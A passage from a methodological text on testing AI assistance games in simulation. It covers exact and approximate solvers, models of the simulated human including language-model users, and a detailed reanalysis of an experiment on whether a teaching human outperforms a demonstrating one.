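Woodward and colleagues' experiment on questions, for example, uses a short L-shaped corridor with one object. Each player sees only the adjacent cells, and each move by the principal carries a penalty of 0.1. In half of the episodes, the assistant can see which kind of object to collect, which discourages the principal from volunteering the information. In the other half, the trained assistant steps into the principal's field of view. The principal then walks until it can see the object, and takes one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

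The agents learned this exchange without being programmed to do it, and it increases their reward. If the object is worth collecting half of the time, an assistant that learned nothing from the principal could earn at most 0.25 on average. The trained assistant earned 0.5, and a penalty of about 0.1 for the principal's moves left 0.4 for the pair. But this world has only eight possible tasks, so the agents were tested on the same tasks they trained on. The result shows that agents can learn to ask and answer a question through training, but not that they could do so on a board they had never seen.

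A comparison can also be trivial because of its baseline. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if an assistant could give the human any environment, one well-chosen environment would reveal the human's reward function, up to its scale and a constant. An assistant that can only unlock two doors at a time has much less power, so the maze tests whether the idea still works without the theorem's assumption. In the first experiment, the human always responded optimally and the assistant saw her complete policy. Its regret fell markedly within a few episodes, well below that of a standard method that saw her in only one maze. But the standard method could not improve, because seeing the same complete policy again gave it no new information.

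The second experiment is more convincing. The human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and the assistant saw one route per episode instead of the whole policy. This time, repeated routes through the same maze helped the standard method, but routes through new mazes helped considerably more. The averages come from only five runs in the first experiment and ten in the second.

Two precautions make a trivial result less likely. One is to run a version in which the effect should vanish. In the drinks world, the assistant should stop asking questions if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.5, and it should ask every time if the coffee never runs out. The other is to remove the part of the agent that supposedly produces the effect. Woodward and colleagues replaced their assistant's network with one that had no memory. The pair's reward fell from 4.6 to 4.1, about what the principal earned alone, and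 the assistant never collected an object.

### Solving the game exactly

Once the world is built, the researcher needs to find the assistant's policy. The surest way is value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the value of each action in each state is easy to see. One step earlier, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, and so on back to the start. Because the assistant doesn't know θ, the algorithm works with conditional plans, such as "make bread now, then tomatoes if the human makes tomatoes, and otherwise meat".

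As the cooking game showed, the standard reduction has to consider every rule that maps recipes to human actions. Malik and colleagues avoid this with a modified Bellman update, the Bellman update being the formula that carries values back by one step. Theirs is:

α(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_next(s′), with the sum running over every possible next state s′.

Here s includes the true θ, α(s) is the value of the assistant's plan in that state, a^R is the plan's first action, and α_next is the value of what the plan prescribes after the human's action a^H. The human knows θ, so given the assistant's plan, she can calculate the value of each of her actions and pick the best one. The "max" represents this choice. The algorithm never discards the human's best reply, so the result is still optimal.

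For a cooking game with two ingredients, the reported times in seconds were:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the speed-up is about 3,500-fold. The theorem guarantees a speed-up on the order of 3³ = 27 for a single backward step, since the human has three actions and there are three recipes. The measured gain is much larger, presumably because the savings compound from step to step. Adding ingredients slows both methods. With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

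The same change makes it possible to plan for a human who makes mistakes. The "max" becomes an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The update requires only that these probabilities depend on what her actions are worth given the assistant's plan, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational human.

An exact solution can contain behaviour the designer didn't think of. In one solution of the cooking game, the assistant starts with meat. A human who wants soup makes tomatoes, as expected, but one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be wasteful if she were working alone, but here it shows the assistant more clearly than making any ingredient would that she doesn't want soup. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, whereas pairs in which the human ignored the assistant's need to learn failed up to half the time.

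### Search and training

Exact methods quickly run out of memory or time, and the usual next step is tree search. The program simulates many possible continuations from the current situation, runs more simulations of actions that have gone well so far, and picks the action with the best average result. Malik and colleagues adapted a standard tree search called POMCP by having it estimate the human's best reply during the search. The right meal gives a reward of 1. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the average reward was 0.631 for their version, 0.429 for the original, and 0.511 for a third method designed for teams whose members see each other's actions. In games with six or seven ingredients, only the adapted version solved the problem within 30,000 simulations.

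The adapted search approaches the optimal value as the number of simulations grows without limit. At 30,000 simulations it is still an approximation, so the result of 0.631 depends on the search as well as the game. Someone who saw only the original program's 0.429 might have concluded that assistance doesn't work very well in this kitchen.

Reinforcement learning does without explicit planning. Woodward and colleagues gave the principal and the assistant a neural network each and trained the two together, with the shared reward as the only signal. Each network had a memory, so the assistant could use what it had seen earlier in the episode. Training on the 25-cell board took 150,000 updates of 100 episodes each, or 15 million episodes per run. The averages over ten runs were:

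| | No charge for moving | Principal pays 0.4 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Pair whose assistant sees the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The trained assistant closed about two-thirds of the gap in the first version and 86% in the second. In the second, it collected 3.2 of the 3.6 itself. The principal had learned to move very little, and the assistant could sometimes infer the target from the principal's lack of movement.

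Training became much less reliable when the agents saw the board as an image. With the original method, 75% of runs collapsed, meaning the pair's reward fell below 0.1 before training ended. A modified method, in which the two networks shared an estimate of how well the pair was doing, reduced this to 64%. At that rate, it takes about 28 attempts to get ten working pairs.

### Telling a failure of training from a failure of the theory

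When a trained assistant doesn't behave as a theorem predicts, either the training fell short or the prediction doesn't apply to this world. Sometimes it is easy to tell which. A principal working alone on the image version of the board earned 3.9, and an assistant can always stand still, so an optimal pair would earn at least that much. A pair that earns less than 0.1 is far from optimal, and its behaviour can't test a theorem about optimal pairs.

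The reward of 4.6 on the ordinary board is harder to interpret. It is 0.3 below the reward of a pair whose assistant knew the target, but even a perfect assistant might need a move or two to find out what to collect. The gap could come from those unavoidable moves, from flawed training, or from both. Separating these causes requires knowing what reward the optimal pair would get.

That calculation is feasible for one layout of this board. There are two possible targets, and in at least one optimal pair the principal acts deterministically. The assistant therefore either knows the target or considers both equally likely, so its belief can take only three values. While the target is unknown, the assistant has 5 possible actions and the principal has 5² possible rules, which makes 125 combinations. Over 640,000 states and ten steps, that is 800 million combinations, which an ordinary computer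 can check in minutes. An exact value averaging 4.6 over the test layouts would mean the training was essentially perfect, while an average of 4.9 would mean the whole gap was a failure of training.

The exact solution also shows whether the predicted behaviour is optimal in the small world. If the optimal pair teaches but the trained pair doesn't, the problem is in the training. If the optimal pair doesn't teach either, more training won't help, and the researcher should check whether the world meets the theorem's assumptions and whether the code is correct.

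Comparing rewards is safer than comparing individual moves, because a game can have several optimal pairs. In the experiment with restricted views, Woodward and colleagues noticed that agents from the same training run tended to open by moving in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between runs. These conventions may be equally good, yet an assistant from one run may do badly with a principal from another. If a pair earns less than the optimal reward, one can freeze the principal's policy and solve for the assistant's best response. A large improvement means the assistant was the weak partner.

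Sometimes the fault lies in a detail of the program. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch agreed with an earlier theorem about learners of its type, which can learn the value of one policy while following another. But Leike and colleagues got this result only after a small change to their code, which made the program record the move that took place when the interruption overrode the agent, instead of the move the agent had chosen. Without that change, Rainbow might have learned to press the button, and someone could have mistaken the bug for evidence against the theorem.

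They also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs in each world, because A2C sometimes became unstable. That is sensible for studying what a well-trained agent does, but estimating how often training produces a safe agent would require including the discarded runs.

An exact comparison isn't always available. In the bandit game, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* reports that trained assistants reduced the regret of all four kinds of imperfect learner, as its theorems had shown to be possible. It attributes a remaining gap in reward to the approximate training method, which is plausible but hard to check. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the author recalls that simulating the human was easy but finding the optimal robot policy was hard. The assistant had to track everything the human might have come to believe from her own experience, a much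 larger unknown than a single θ. In such cases a researcher can shrink the game, say to two options and a few rounds, until it can be solved exactly, and then check whether the same training method finds that solution.

### When nobody can compute the best pair

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published a long-run guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. Unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than that in every game.

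The number comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists its response to each human action, and for each goal the human picks the entry that serves it best. A new entry helps less when the menu already has good ones. Efficient methods can approximately solve problems of this kind, and the largest fraction of the optimum they can guarantee is 1 − 1/e. Because the two players learn separately, each must also adapt as the other changes. In the proof, the human's algorithm rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to adapt.

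This hardness result doesn't prevent us from exactly solving a world small enough to search completely. In a one-round game with four actions per player and two goals, there are 4² × 4⁴ = 4,096 pairs of policies, and a computer can try them all. With ten goals there are about 268 million pairs, and with twenty about 280 trillion. Cleverer exact methods can solve larger games than brute force can, but none can stay efficient in every game as the games grow.

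In a larger world, then, a good algorithm can produce a pair that falls short of the optimum. A bad algorithm may still be the cause, because 63% is a worst-case guarantee and many games are easier.

Reaching 63% also does not show that a pair behaves as the theorems about optimal pairs predict. On the 25-cell board without a penalty for moving, the principal alone earned 4.0 of a possible 4.9 or so (82%). In the paperclip game, the pair without teaching earned more than 99% of what it could have earned if the assistant had known θ. Both results would pass a test for teaching that only required a score above 63%, although neither involved teaching.

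For worlds that are too large to solve, an easier calculation gives an upper limit on the best pair's reward. If the assistant knows θ, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem with no beliefs to track, and its optimal value is at least as high as the best pair's in the real game. If that limit is 4.9 on the 25-cell board, the trained pair's 4.6 is at least 94% of the best possible reward. But Woodward and colleagues' 4.9 also came from a trained pair, not an exact solution, so the true limit may be slightly higher.

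## Simulating the human

A solver finds the best assistant for whatever human a researcher programs, so what a result means depends largely on the choice of human. Every test needs one model to generate the human's actions and one inside the assistant to supply the likelihoods P(a | s, θ) that it uses to interpret those actions. There are many models to choose from, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight in their Minecraft game alone.

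### Perfect and noisy choosers

The simplest simulated human always takes the action with the highest value. This model suits tests of a theorem about optimal play, because the theorem assumes such a human, but it is a bad model for interpreting real people. A person who wants gold might open the wrong door by mistake. If the assistant assigns zero probability to a gold-seeker opening that door, Bayes' rule reduces the probability that the person wants gold to zero, and no later action can raise it.

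The usual alternative is a Boltzmann-rational human, like the one in the product game. In general, her choice probabilities are:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)), where the sum is over all available actions a′.

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a human with reward parameter θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and carries on from there. If she has two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0, she chooses the better one with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). That is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 5.

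For a given β, the chance that the human picks the better action depends only on the gap between the two values. If the actions are worth 1 and 0.9, a human with β = 5 picks the better one 62% of the time. She often makes mistakes that lose little value but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites a long record of researchers using this rule as a practical model of human choice. The rule suits tests in which the assistant has to cope with occasional human errors.

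A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, a human with β = 0.5 behaves exactly as the human with β = 5 did before. Two papers that report β = 5 may therefore describe very different people.

### Ties and duplicate actions

The Boltzmann formula sums over the listed actions, so its output depends on how the programmer lists them. Suppose the action worth 0 is placing a block in the wrong spot, and the program lists it once for each of ten orientations that make no difference. At β = 1, the probability of the better action drops from 73% to 2.72 / 12.72 = 21%. At β = 5, it drops from 99.3% to 93.7%.

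Duplicate actions also change what the assistant learns. In the block-building example, a block at the side doubled the odds of shape A and raised the assistant's belief in A from 0.3 to 0.46, because a literal human, who ignores the assistant, is half as likely to put it there if she wants B as if she wants A. If the program treats the tower's four sides as four separate actions, a perfectly rational human who wants A picks any given side with probability 1/4, and one who wants B picks it with probability 1/5. The odds of A then rise by a factor of only 1.25, and the belief ends at 0.35, even though the task is the same.

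Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the problem by treating placements that differ only by a shift or a rotation as one action. Another fix uses De Peuter and Kaski's version of the formula, which multiplies each exponential by a prior weight for that action. Ten copies of an action can then split the weight of a single action, which restores the original 73%.

Genuine ties remain after this cleaning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if two goals make exactly the same actions best, a perfectly rational literal human's choice does not change the assistant's belief.

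### A human who teaches

Programmers usually build a pedagogic human on top of a literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a Boltzmann-rational human who ignores the assistant. They then add an assistant that assumes the human behaves this way, updates its belief accordingly and picks a response. The pedagogic human works out how that assistant would respond to each of her possible actions, and values each action by what the two of them would achieve together. A pragmatic assistant then interprets the actions it observes as those of this pedagogic human.

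In the second step, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's pedagogic human expects an assistant that sometimes slips. If she expected one that never does, the teaching could disappear altogether. Suppose such an assistant starts with a belief of 0.3 in shape A. It will complete shape B whatever she does, so the side and the top are worth the same to her whichever shape she wants, and she has no reason to prefer the informative move. Occasional slips make one move slightly better than the other, and a sufficiently rational human will act on the difference.

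A pedagogic human is the right choice for testing whether an assistant can benefit from teaching, but such a test doesn't show how often people teach.

### When one model does both jobs

On the door board, the assistant's belief that the human wanted gold rose to 0.75 because, in its model, a human opens the east door with probability 0.9 when they want gold and 0.3 when they want wood. If simulated humans choose doors with the same probabilities, three-quarters of those who open the east door will want gold, and the assistant's belief will be accurate. It would be just as accurate with any other pair of probabilities, as long as the model and the simulation shared them. If real people choose doors differently, no number of simulated games will reveal the error.

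A test is circular when the assistant's assumed model of the human also generates the human's actions. A good result then confirms the algebra and the solver, which is enough for checking a program or illustrating a theorem, but it is not evidence that the assistant would help real people.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading a matched test can be. Its game is about coordination rather than a hidden reward. A human and an AI partner move around a 64-cell board. Each can reach two of four goals, and they score if both end at the same type of goal.

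The realistic simulated human is a neural network trained to predict the next move in games recorded from 190 online workers, who played 30 games each. It predicted 79% of moves correctly for workers who were not in its training data, compared with 45% for a model that takes the shortest path. Some of that gap may arise because several paths can be equally short. A person who has to go three cells up and two across has two equally good first moves, and a model that predicts only one of them will often be wrong.

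They then trained one AI partner for each of three simulated humans: one who plays optimally, one who imitates the recorded moves, and an imitator who also guesses the partner's goal and adjusts. The average scores over 10,000 boards were:

| Simulated human in the test | Partner trained for the optimal human | Partner trained for the imitator | Partner trained for the imitator who guesses goals |
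|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Imitator | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Imitator who guesses goals | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Each simulated human scored highest with the partner trained for it, although the lead in the first row is less than 0.01. A test with only one simulated human could therefore have favored any of the three partners, depending on which human it used. Yu and colleagues then recruited 400 people to compare the partners, and the one trained for the goal-guessing human scored highest with them.

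A simulated human trained on recordings of real people suits a test that needs realistic mistakes, provided the recordings come from a similar task. In the experiment with 400 people, nobody told the players which goal to reach, and the network's accuracy fell to 73%.

Researchers have three main remedies for circularity. They can generate the human's actions with one model and have the assistant interpret them with another. They can draw the simulated humans from a varied population. Or they can hold one model out of design and training for the final test. All three protect only against the kinds of error that the chosen models cover.

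### A human who is still learning what she wants

In an ordinary assistance game, the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a human who has to learn it. A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the assistant decides which one to pull. Only the human sees whether that arm pays out. Regret is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

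Chan and colleagues proved that one human can do better than another alone but worse when assisted. Their main example is a human who stays with an arm that has just given a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. She does badly alone because she leaves even the best arm whenever it gives no reward, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But her suggestions reveal whether each pull gave a reward. After the assistant pulls arm 3, she suggests arm 3 again if it gave a reward and a different arm if it didn't. The assistant can therefore play as well as someone who sees the rewards directly, so the best assistant for her achieves the lowest regret possible in the game. A more sensible learner may change her suggestions only slowly and so reveal less.

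According to a second theorem, the assistant can choose the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f only if the human's suggestions carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a maximum error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

The experiments used four arms, 50 rounds and five kinds of learner, with 100,000 simulated games for each. The best unaided learner followed the Gittins index, a near-optimal rule from bandit theory, and had an average regret of 3.2. The stay-or-switch human with a trained assistant came close, at 3.5. The Gittins learner's own assistant reduced her reward by 0.71, which implies a regret of about 3.9, so with assistance she did worse than the stay-or-switch human. This reversal is weak evidence for the theorem because it came from poor training, and an assistant that simply copied her suggestions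 would have kept her regret at 3.2. The better evidence is that, across the learners and several variants of them, regret with assistance was lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (a correlation of −0.82).

Chan and colleagues also paired each human with assistants trained for somebody else, which is the first remedy for circularity. The changes in reward compared with no assistance include these:

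| Actual human | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she already knows the best arm | Assistant assumes she usually picks the arm with the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
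| Favours arms that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Follows the Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A test with only matched pairs would have produced the first column of numbers but not the second. The third is more encouraging, since one wrong model still helped every learner who had room to improve. These learners all make choices that depend on their experience, so an assistant that expects some kind of learning can make use of those choices.

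The stay-or-switch human is such a good partner partly because her suggestions carry no penalty. In versions of the game where the machine pulls whatever arm she picks, she loses much of her advantage. All five learners come from bandit theory and psychology rather than from recordings of people playing this game.

### A human with an unknown bias

People who know what they want can still choose badly in systematic ways, and the assistant may not know which biases a given person has. Suppose someone planning a day trip keeps turning down a museum 600 metres from her route. She may dislike museums or dislike changing her plans. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot always separate a person's biases from her goals.

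Their own assistant tries to infer both the human's reward and her biases during play. It only gives advice, and the human decides. The simulated human first picks an action by the Boltzmann formula. She then compares it with the advised action and switches with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · gain)), where the gain is how much better the advised action looks to her and β₂ is a separate rationality parameter for this easier choice. After each reaction, the assistant updates a joint belief about her reward and biases. It plans ahead with a tree search that accounts for what her reactions will reveal. For instance, it might suggest a museum around the corner to find out whether distance was the problem.

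In the trip-planning simulation, the human chose among 100 sights. About half of the simulated humans had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, the assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than versions that assumed everyone had it or nobody did.

In a second simulation, the human managed stocks of three products over 50 time steps, planning with a single demand forecast that could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Over 20 runs, the human earned an average reward of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A fully automated system that knew the true reward earned 187.6.

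These humans varied in their goals and biases, so the experiments partly apply the second remedy. But they all followed the decision rule that the assistant assumed, and De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test a wrong model of the human. The results show that an assistant can detect a bias that its model already includes. It might mistake a person with some other bias for a person with a different goal.

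### Language models as users

A conversation has no short list of actions to put into the Boltzmann formula, so researchers who study chat assistants often prompt a language model to play the user instead. They give it a goal that the assistant can't see, which makes the set-up resemble an assistance game. This kind of simulated human suits open-ended dialogue and quick comparisons of many assistants.

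It is also prone to circularity. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model prompted to role-play. Another was the same model after further training, or fine-tuning, on what real users had written to chatbots. A third, fine-tuned on later conversations, stayed out of the training and served only as a test. Other language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

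| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Held out | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In tests with the prompted user, both kinds of training seem to add 20 points. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people do writing tasks with pairs of these assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time. The held-out user ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it also gave the one trained with the prompted user a 12-point improvement that didn't show up in people's preferences.

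Fine-tuned user simulators are improving quickly. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, which produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator. Real conversations still scored considerably higher for naturalness.

Two studies compared language-model users with people on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models bring the same 165 requests to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity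 to people, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an average can hide large errors. They chose 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always completed, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the overall rate was 45.2%, but the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation and only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Some mismatch is to be expected, because five simulated runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real success was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard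 American English (11.7). In both studies, people played customers from written instructions, so real customers could differ further.

A value-learning assistant learns from how users react to what it does, so those reactions matter more than politeness. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

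Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it objected 21% of the time if the chatbot's position was correct and 49% if it was wrong, while the rates for real users hardly differed (19% and 24%). Luna sometimes even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. An assistant that practised with this user would learn to treat an objection as a sign of a factual error, when a real user may just disagree. Other models came closer to real users. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it reacted to disagreement much as people do but objected at least twice as often overall. The language model Huang used to classify the replies missed some of the milder disagreements.

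Using several language models gives less variety than it seems to. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries and compared the answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they could agree closely and all be wrong. Zerhoudi then used real survey answers from seven of the countries to estimate the shared error on each question. Subtracting it from the predictions for the other five countries cut the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

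## Running a comparison: does a human who teaches do better than one who only demonstrates?

Two studies address the prediction that a human who teaches does better than one who only demonstrates. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had simulated humans demonstrate a task on a grid to an assistant that treats every human as an ordinary demonstrator. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed a block-building game in which the assistant can expect the human to teach and can learn everything it needs to know from a single move.

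### The navigation experiment

In the first half of each episode, the learning phase, a simulated human steers a robot around a map, starting in the middle and moving one square at a time. The assistant then takes over from a random square and acts alone for the second half, the deployment phase.

The map has either 3 or 10 features. Each feature has a value that is highest at a fixed centre and fades with distance, and both players know where the centres are. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of its feature values, and the weights make up θ. Each weight is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a feature can raise or lower the reward around its centre.

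The assistant uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes the human picks a path with probability proportional to exp(β × the path's total reward), which applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths instead of single actions. It adds up each feature over the squares she visited, then looks for weights under which its model produces the same totals on average. In the deployment phase, it acts to maximize reward under those weights.

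Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two humans. The expert collects as much reward as possible during her own half. The teacher picks the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) stands for the path's feature totals and φ_θ for the totals that the assistant would expect from someone with the true weights. The first term is the reward she collects. The second penalises her for giving the assistant misleading totals, and η sets the size of that penalty.

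A map with only two places worth visiting shows how the rule works. Hill A is worth 1 per step and hill B is worth 0.8. The human has ten steps, and for simplicity walking takes no time. The assistant already knows what A is worth and assumes β = 2, so it expects a human with these preferences to spend six steps on A and four on B. The expert spends all ten on A. Because she never visits B, the assistant infers that B has the lowest possible value, −1. If a teacher spends six steps on A and four on B, the assistant infers the correct value, 0.8.

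Teaching lowers the human's own reward by 0.8, because each step on B earns 0.2 less than a step on A. Suppose the assistant also has ten steps and starts on B, four steps away from A across squares that give no reward. It walks to A and earns 6 after the expert's demonstration, but stays on B and earns 8 after the teacher's. The lesson makes no difference if the assistant starts on A, so if both starts are equally likely, the assistant gains 1 on average from teaching, while the human loses 0.8.

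The result is sensitive to η. In this example, the teacher ignores B if η is below 0.014 and spends the full four steps on it if η is above 0.1. At 0.05 she spends three, and the assistant infers that B is worth 0.58. It then expects 5.8 from staying on B and 6 from walking to A, so it leaves, and the reward she gave up to teach it is wasted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose η before the game by cross-validation, trying values on some games and checking them on others.

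### Three measures that barely agree

The experiment had four conditions, one for each combination of human and number of features. Each condition used 500 random settings of θ, and both humans faced the same settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the assistant's success in three ways:

- The regret of the assistant's policy.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the paths that a noisy human would take under the inferred weights and under the true ones. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
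- The ordinary straight-line distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones.

The teacher did better than the expert on all three measures. The difference on the second and third was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

The measures were only loosely related. Their Cronbach's α, a statistic psychologists use to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing, was 0.47. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, a review of such questionnaires, gives 0.70 as the usual threshold for good consistency but notes that very short scales often score low. For three equally variable measures, an α of 0.47 implies an average correlation of about 0.23, and even an α of 0.70 would require an average correlation of only 0.44.

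*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness of straight-line distance that helps to explain the disagreement. Two reward functions can be far apart and still rank all policies identically, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. On the two-hill map, the true values are 1 and 0.8. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.64 away from the truth but favour the better hill, while estimates of 0.8 and 1 are only 0.28 away but favour the worse one. The divergence has a similar problem, because halving every reward makes the modelled human wander more even though the best policy stays the same.

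Skalse and colleagues propose measures that remove differences between reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, such as overall scale, and then compute a distance. They prove that these measures bound the worst-case regret from above and below. They also criticise optimising the inferred reward and scoring the resulting policy, because this takes a lot of computation and mixes errors in inference with errors in optimisation. Neither objection matters much on a map small enough to solve exactly, so regret is the right primary measure here.

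However, the experiment's definition of regret covers only the assistant's policy and leaves out the reward the teacher gives up during her own half. In the two-hill example, teaching reduces average regret by 1 but raises the pair's total reward by only 0.2. The results should also include total reward, because the theorem that prompted the experiment is about total reward and the teacher's rule accounts for her own reward.

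### How large is the effect?

For every measure, the F statistic for the choice of human was above 962, with p < 0.0001. F compares the variation that the choice of human explains with the variation that remains.

Such p-values are easy to obtain in a simulation. White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, give two reasons to ignore them. Researchers can make a p-value as small as they like by running the program more times, and since they programmed the conditions differently, they already know that the hypothesis of no difference is false. For example, in 24,000 runs of a rocky reef model, the way lobsters hunt had an effect with p < 10⁻¹⁵, but the modellers looked at the output and concluded that the effect was small. Its F was 67.5, which in an ordinary analysis of variance would correspond to less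 than 1% of the variation.

The second reason is weaker for the grid. The expert and the teacher behave differently, but an approximate teacher can do worse than an expert, as the one with η = 0.05 did, so the direction of the difference is worth checking.

The effect is also much larger on the grid than on the reef. For experiments that test the same subjects in both conditions, *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments*, a meta-analysis of word-recognition studies, converts F to an effect size with d = √(F/n). An F of 962 gives d = 1.4 if n is 500, or 1.0 if the analysis combined both numbers of features, which would make n 1,000. The average advantage of teaching is therefore at least about as large as the standard deviation of that advantage across values of θ. If the advantages followed a bell curve, the teacher would do better for between 84% and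 92% of the settings.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends an effect size that accounts for pairing when the question is about differences within a subject, as it is here. But pairing can make a modest difference look large. If regret varies equally for the two humans and their results have a correlation of 0.9, a paired d of 1.4 means that average regret differs by 0.6 ordinary standard deviations. It is hard to judge practical value from either effect size without knowing the reward itself. In the paperclip game, teaching removed nearly all the regret but added only 0.4% to the reward.

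### What the assistant expects

In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, which sets how rational the assistant assumes the human to be. The teacher's regret was lowest at an intermediate value of β.

The two-hill map shows why. The following table gives the value that the assistant infers for B from the number of steps the human spends there:

| Steps on B | β = 0.2 | β = 2 | β = 50 |
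|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 2, the human can convey six reasonably spaced values. At β = 50, the assistant assumes a person would almost never step on B unless it were nearly as good as A, so she cannot convey a value of 0.3. At β = 0.2, the assistant treats most behaviour as noise, and anything short of an even split leaves its estimate at the minimum. An assistant that expects some mistakes can therefore learn more from a teacher than an assistant that expects none, even if the teacher never makes a mistake.

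### Judging the result

The theorem concerns an exact best response to an assistant that holds a full Bayesian belief and acts on the average θ. In the experiment, the human follows an approximate rule and the assistant acts on a single estimate. This difference can matter because, after the expert's ten steps on A, an assistant that averaged over its belief would value B at about −0.5 instead of −1. The result therefore supports the theorem's general idea without testing its exact policies. An exact best response would earn at least as much in total against the same assistant, so the approximation makes a success more convincing and would have made a failure hard to interpret.

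A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether teaching might have an advantage only because the human gives a single demonstration. That is plausible. An expert who started on B would stay there, since staying earns 8 and walking to A earns 6, so she would reveal B's value without trying to teach. Several short demonstrations from different squares might remove much of that advantage. Another reviewer wondered whether teaching helped in the paperclip game only because the human and the machine had different abilities. The grid experiment largely answers this, because both can make the same moves there.

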